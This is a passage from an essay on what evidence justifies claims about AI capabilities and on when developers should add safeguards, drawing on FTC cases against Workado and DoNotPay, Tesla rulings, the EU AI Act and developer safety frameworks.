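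How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose a company needs its new model to get at least 60% on a set of maths problems, and its past forecasts for that test have missed by about 5 points. If the forecast is 80%, the company can probably go ahead. If it is 62%, the company should run the test. Rules that use training computation to decide which models need closer examination require even less accuracy, since the prediction only has to be roughly right about which models those are.

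Even a good prediction doesn't justify writing "it gets 80%", which implies that someone has tested this model. "It should get about 80%" makes clear that the figure is predicted from other models. The distinction matters most for abilities that depend on chance during training. If Zhao and colleagues had told a buyer that half of their networks of a certain size could add 40-digit numbers, she would still have had to test hers to find out whether it could.

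## Who must prove what: product claims and safety thresholds

A company often has to decide what to tell customers about a model, and how tightly to guard it, before anyone is sure what the model can do. Consumer law calls for evidence before a seller claims that a product can do something, whereas safety rules for the most powerful models increasingly call for evidence before a developer assumes that a model can't do something dangerous.

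Suppose a company suspects that its new model can find serious security flaws, but its tests are inconclusive. The company may have to guard the model as if it had this ability, but could get into legal trouble for advertising the ability to security firms.

### A detector tested on the wrong text

The US Federal Trade Commission enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices. One of its cases concerned Workado, an Arizona company that sold a tool meant to detect AI-written text. Workado claimed on its website that the tool was 98.3% accurate and could recognise text from systems including ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. From September 2023, customers could pay $49 a month for unlimited use.

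According to the Federal Trade Commission's August 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway built the model behind Workado's tool for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and put their test results online. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the results on academic text, though its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain writing. The students had also tested the model on non-academic text, with much worse results.

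| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text, as advertised | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on a mix of human and AI text that wasn't academic | 74.5% |
| Share of non-academic AI text that the model detected | 53.2% |

Of the two lower figures, one is the detector's overall accuracy, which includes the human writing it correctly recognises, and the other, 53.2%, is the share of AI text it catches. If both came from one test with equal amounts of human and AI text, the model recognised about 96% of the human text. A marketer who wants to know whether a detector would flag her AI-written copy needs the 53.2% figure, while someone worried about falsely accusing human writers would care more about the 96%. A Federal Trade Commission press release nevertheless gives 53% as the tool's accuracy on general text.

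The Commission charged that Workado's claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. The second ground can apply even if the claim is true, because a seller who makes up a figure that turns out to be right still had no basis for it at the time.

Workado settled, and the Federal Trade Commission's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) explains that the company may make claims about how well its detectors work only if it has reliable evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. This is useful because a customer who reads "tested on research abstracts" can see that the test may not apply to her advertisements. According to the Commission, the final order requires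 Workado to have the evidence when it makes a claim and to keep it.

None of this sets a minimum number of trials or a minimum score. A company could lawfully advertise a detector that is right 74.5% of the time, provided it gives that figure and says what the figure covers.

### The robot lawyer

DoNotPay had even less evidence for its claim. It advertised its subscription service, which cost $36 every two months, as "the world's first robot lawyer." According to the Federal Trade Commission's January 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, when an assault victim chose the "Sue Now" feature, the chatbot asked for a short phrase about the incident. It then produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning about what a court might order.

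DoNotPay had not tested whether the service worked like a human lawyer. It had no lawyers checking the documents, and its staff hadn't tested the quality of the output from most of the legal features. The company also promoted a feature that would check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations, using only the owner's email address. The Commission alleged that this feature didn't do what DoNotPay claimed.

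DoNotPay's claim needed tests of the system its customers were paying for, which took one short phrase from them as input. The service was partly built on OpenAI's ChatGPT, which might well have written a better letter if given the facts of the case, but evidence of that wouldn't have supported the claim. Drew McDermott's advice about renaming programs would also have helped. "Letter template with a chatbot" is a fair description of the feature, and few people would expect something with that name to account for time limits on lawsuits.

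DoNotPay also settled, so no court has ruled on the allegations in either case. The Federal Trade Commission's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) describes the main restriction, which bars DoNotPay from claiming that any of its online services works like a human lawyer or other professional unless it has reliable evidence. The final order also required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

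Commissioner Andrew Ferguson wrote separately that the case held AI companies to the same standard of honesty as every other industry and shouldn't be mistaken for regulation of AI as such. He also saw little public benefit in stopping a company from honestly advertising a system that does less than a lawyer.

### Cars that will drive themselves later

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading its customers, in a case that centered on the word "capability". From May 2021, Tesla advertised driver-assistance features under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Its website described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", but a driver had to supervise the car at all times.

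At a hearing in June 2024, Tesla's lawyers pointed to the company's many notices that drivers had to supervise these features, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). They also argued that "capabilities" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates, not that they were already autonomous.

This second reply is like saying that a model can add in base 9 because more training would teach it to. The owner would keep the same car, but different software would be driving it. Tesla could have claimed only that the car already had all the cameras and computing power such software would need. That claim would be about the present, but it is hard to get evidence for it before the software exists.

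In December 2025, the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that both names were misleading. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), cars with these features couldn't operate as autonomous vehicles either when the advertisements appeared or at the time of the decision. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and sales licences for 30 days. The department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the sales suspension by addressing the name "Autopilot".

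Tesla had already renamed its other feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that by February 2026 Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and so kept its licences. That month, Tesla sued to reverse the decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026) quotes Tesla's argument that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that they don't make the car autonomous.

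If that is true, a customer who read everything would have known what she was buying. But many people know a product mainly by its name, and "Full Self-Driving" describes something the product didn't do. Adding "Supervised" puts the main condition in the name.

Customers have had less success suing Tesla as a group. In October 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, broke up a class action over a statement on Tesla's website about the cars' hardware. It did so because there was no proof that all the members had seen the statement, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The ruling covers who can sue together and doesn't settle whether the hardware was good enough.

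### What companies may tell investors

US securities law gives predictions more protection. A rule Congress passed in 1995 protects companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements that turn out to be wrong, if the company identifies them as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make the results different. That rule and a parallel section of the U.S. Code, *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, cover only statements about the future, so neither protects a false statement of present fact.

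An AI company could therefore tell investors, "We expect our agent to handle refunds without staff by the end of next year", and explain what might go wrong. The rule would probably protect the company even if the agent never managed it. It wouldn't protect the present-tense claim "our agent handles refunds without staff" if employees were quietly finishing half of the refunds.

Statements often mix predictions with facts. FindLaw's *Application Of The Safe Harbor For Forward-Looking Statements* describes *Harris v. Ivax*, a 1999 case in which an appeals court protected a disclosure that combined predictions with historical facts. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of claims over Tesla's 2017 statements about its ability to make 5,000 cars a week. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* reads the decision as protecting goals that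 rest on assumptions about present facts, if they come with proper warnings. "We are on track to automate refunds" might count as such a goal, though most people would also take it as a report of current progress.

Pillsbury's *When is a cautionary statement not meaningful* explains that if a company warns that something might happen when it knows it is already happening, the warning is not meaningful and the company loses its protection. For example, a company that knows its agent mishandles one refund in five can't rely on a warning that the agent "may make mistakes".

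Investors also sued Tesla over its claims about self-driving. A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2024, finding that most of the statements were protected predictions, too general to sue over, or not false when Tesla made them (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed*, 2024). The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 2 December 2025 (Perera, *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*, 2025). Two weeks later, California found Tesla's advertising misleading.

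The two results are compatible. The investors had to identify false statements and show that Elon Musk had the state of mind the law requires, and they did neither. California only had to decide whether two product names and the text around them misled people about cars that were already for sale.

### Presuming a capability from computation

The European Union's AI Act (2024) places extra duties on developers of models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators can test for these capabilities, but Article 51 also presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in total.

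By the rough formula 6*ND*, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would take about 1.02 × 10²⁵, and the presumption would apply. The threshold determines which developers have to come forward with evidence, even though the extra two trillion tokens are unlikely to suddenly produce high-impact capabilities. It doesn't rise automatically as the most advanced models improve, so a model that barely crosses it in 2026 is probably well behind the leaders.

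Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the computation threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can include evidence that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, it might show that training was so inefficient that the model scores far below the leading ones. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model this way if it used less computation but has equivalent capabilities or impact.

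The law presumes a capability but leaves it to the developer to disprove a risk. Since a model can have the capability without posing the risk, a developer might concede that its model is as capable as the leading models and argue that something about it makes the capability harmless.

The extra duties include evaluating the model, testing how it responds to attempts at misuse, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. Much of this work helps to check whether the presumption was right. That makes a crude rule easier to justify, even though predictions from scale have a mixed record on particular tasks. The developer of a harmless model that exceeds the threshold has to do some unnecessary testing, but nobody has to tell the public that the model is dangerous.

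### "High", "cannot rule out" and "Critical"

Developers have also made rules for themselves. OpenAI sorts models by how much they could help with serious harm and requires special safeguards at the "High" and "Critical" levels. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could use a web browser and other tools, as High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI described this as a precaution, as it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, which was how it defined High.

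Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies released models with additional safeguards that year because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections, without having decided whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it classified the model as Critical. OpenAI's 2025 framework reserved that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

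The August statement would be true of any model whose tests left the question open, even one that had never broken into anything. The September statement needs positive evidence, such as successful attacks on realistic targets or results that predict such attacks well. OpenAI had a good reason to change its description if it had seen Astra do new things in between. If it had only become more worried about being wrong, it had a reason to strengthen the safeguards and keep the August wording. Outsiders can't tell which happened from the new label, so they have to look at the test results.

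As the experiments with hidden abilities showed, failing to find an ability is fairly weak evidence that a model lacks it. If a tester runs a dangerous task 59 times and the model never succeeds, she can say with 95% confidence that its success rate under those conditions is below about 5%. The chance that the model has the ability could still be higher than 5%, because it depends a lot on how hard she tried to bring the ability out.

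### Leaving room for later improvement

A model can also get better after its test, because developers train it further and users find better prompts and tools. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, included a safety margin for this. It measured progress in *effective compute*, which counts an improvement in training methods as if it were extra computation. Anthropic planned to test its models each time effective compute grew fourfold, and to set its warning line at one-sixth of the level at which it expected a model to become dangerous.

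Suppose a model would become dangerous at 100 units of effective compute. With a sixfold margin, the warning line would be at about 17. A model that passed its test at 16 units could grow to 64 before its next test, which is well below 100. With a fourfold margin, the line would be at 25, and a model that passed at 24 could reach 96 by the next test, leaving almost no time to prepare safeguards.

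The margin relies on extrapolation, and when the company wrote the first version of the policy, it couldn't know that a factor of six was right. But if the factor is too large, the company introduces safeguards earlier than it needed to, whereas a seller who extrapolates too far in an advertisement leaves customers with a product that doesn't work.

Anthropic's 2024 revision relied more on judgment, with staff informally forecasting whether further training and better elicitation would improve the results before the next round of tests. Anthropic would also treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show otherwise. Six months of improvements in training and elicitation were enough to require a new assessment, even without a larger model.

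The version that took effect in February 2026 was a complete rewrite, built around published risk reports and safety roadmaps. It dropped the earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Readers of a risk report should therefore check how much later improvement it allows for, and what the company has committed to do if the improvement exceeds that.

### When precautions pay

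In an invented example, safeguards cost 1 unit whether or not a model turns out to be dangerous, and a dangerous model without safeguards does 20 units of damage. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected damage without safeguards is 20*p*. Safeguards that work perfectly are therefore worth paying for when 20*p* is more than 1, which means when *p* is above 5%.

Safeguards that prevent only half the damage save 10*p*, so they are worth their cost only when *p* is above 10%. If safeguards prevent all the damage but the developer would bear only a quarter of it, the developer saves 5*p* and has no financial reason to act until *p* reaches 20%. Between 5% and 20%, these safeguards would save money overall but not for the company, which is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to the company.

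We can treat a product claim the same way. Suppose customers gain 1 unit if a seller tells them about an ability the product has, and lose 4 if the seller tells them about one it lacks. The claim does them more good than harm only if *p* is greater than 4(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 80%.

In both cases, a step is worth taking when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*),

where *L* is the loss if the model lacks the ability and *G* is the gain if it has it.

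| Step | Gain if the model has the ability | Loss if it doesn't | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| Tell customers that it has the ability | 1 | 4 | 80% |

A company that thinks there is a 30% chance its model has an ability should add the safeguards and leave the ability out of its advertisements. These steps are consistent because neither requires the company to believe that the model has the ability.

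So under both kinds of rule, a lack of evidence doesn't entitle anyone to say that a model has an ability, or that it lacks one. At 30%, "our model can't help anyone attack a network" would be as unjustified as the advertisement. What we should do until there is better evidence depends on how bad each mistake would be. Both kinds of rule also require the company to do the testing, since it has the model and can usually test it more cheaply than anyone else.

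The 80% isn't enough to justify a plain statement, though. Before a lottery draw, someone with one of a million tickets can be almost certain she will lose, but it would be wrong for her to say that she has lost. Philosophers often use such cases to argue that we shouldn't assert something just because it is very probable. Likewise, a seller who knows that nine in ten models of a certain size can add long numbers, but hasn't tested its own, shouldn't say that its model can.

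The calculation also goes wrong if the damage is so large that almost any probability justifies precautions. If the harm from an unguarded failure were 20,000 instead of 20, safeguards would be justified at any probability above 0.005%, and hardly any practical test could show that the probability is lower than that. Every model would then need the strictest safeguards, including one that can only add. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" for governments, which can entrench ineffective measures by acting early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. Being unable to rule out an ability is therefore not a sufficient reason for precautions. The developer should also have some positive reason for concern, such as success on easier versions of the task, and should say roughly how likely it thinks the ability is.

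### When "treated as" becomes "is"

One objection is that people will forget the distinction. A developer might write that it is treating a model as High out of caution, a headline might then call it a High-risk model, and a year later someone might cite it as the first model that could help to make biological weapons. This worry is realistic, since even the regulator's press release about Workado reported the share of AI text that a tool detected as the tool's overall accuracy.

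Developers can also benefit when people mistake a precautionary label for a claim about what a model can do now. Calling a model "too dangerous to release without special safeguards" makes it sound powerful, and a company might be happy for investors to believe that it is. If the company repeats the label in a sales brochure, the label becomes a product claim and needs the same evidence as any other product claim.

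This supports better labels, but it doesn't show that developers should wait for proof before adding safeguards. Part of the problem is that OpenAI has used one word, "High", both for what a model can do and for how carefully the company treats it. Anthropic's announcement about Claude Opus 4 separated the two more clearly, because ASL-3 was the name of a set of protections and the company said it hadn't determined whether the model's capabilities required them. A report could go further by always stating the two separately, as in "Safeguards: High. Finding: no success in 59 attempts, ability not ruled out." Some readers would still drop the finding, but it would be harder to overlook beside the safeguard level.

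### Whether the stakes change the evidence

Another objection is that the same test results should be equally strong evidence whatever the stakes. If 59 failed attempts to write a publishable poem are good evidence that a model can't write one, 59 failed attempts to design a pathogen should be equally good evidence that it can't design one.

Philosophers of science had this argument in the 1950s. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that we want to be much surer that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He argued that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, scientists deciding whether to accept one have to consider how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses,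 because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it.

Jeffrey's division of labour suits the threshold calculation. The tester estimates *p*, and the stakes enter only through *L* and *G*. Someone who raises *p* from 10% to 60% because the model might be dangerous has misjudged *p* and counted the danger twice.

Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply. He said that to report a probability, a scientist has to accept that it is about right, and so has to decide when the estimate is good enough. This is partly right, because a tester has to stop at some point, and she should stop later when more depends on the answer. She might try 50 prompts, further training and a month of work by specialists for a pathogen, but spend only an afternoon on a poem. High stakes are a good reason to collect more evidence, but they don't change how strongly a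 given set of results supports a conclusion.

The same results can support different conclusions for a seller and a safety tester, even when they agree on the evidence. Customers of the product that always sends the plain prompt will get the accuracy measured with that prompt, so the seller should quote 68 correct sums out of 100, not the 94 that the same model got when asked to work step by step. If adding were dangerous and anyone could write their own prompt, the safety tester should use the 94, because a person who wanted to misuse the model would look for the prompt that worked best.
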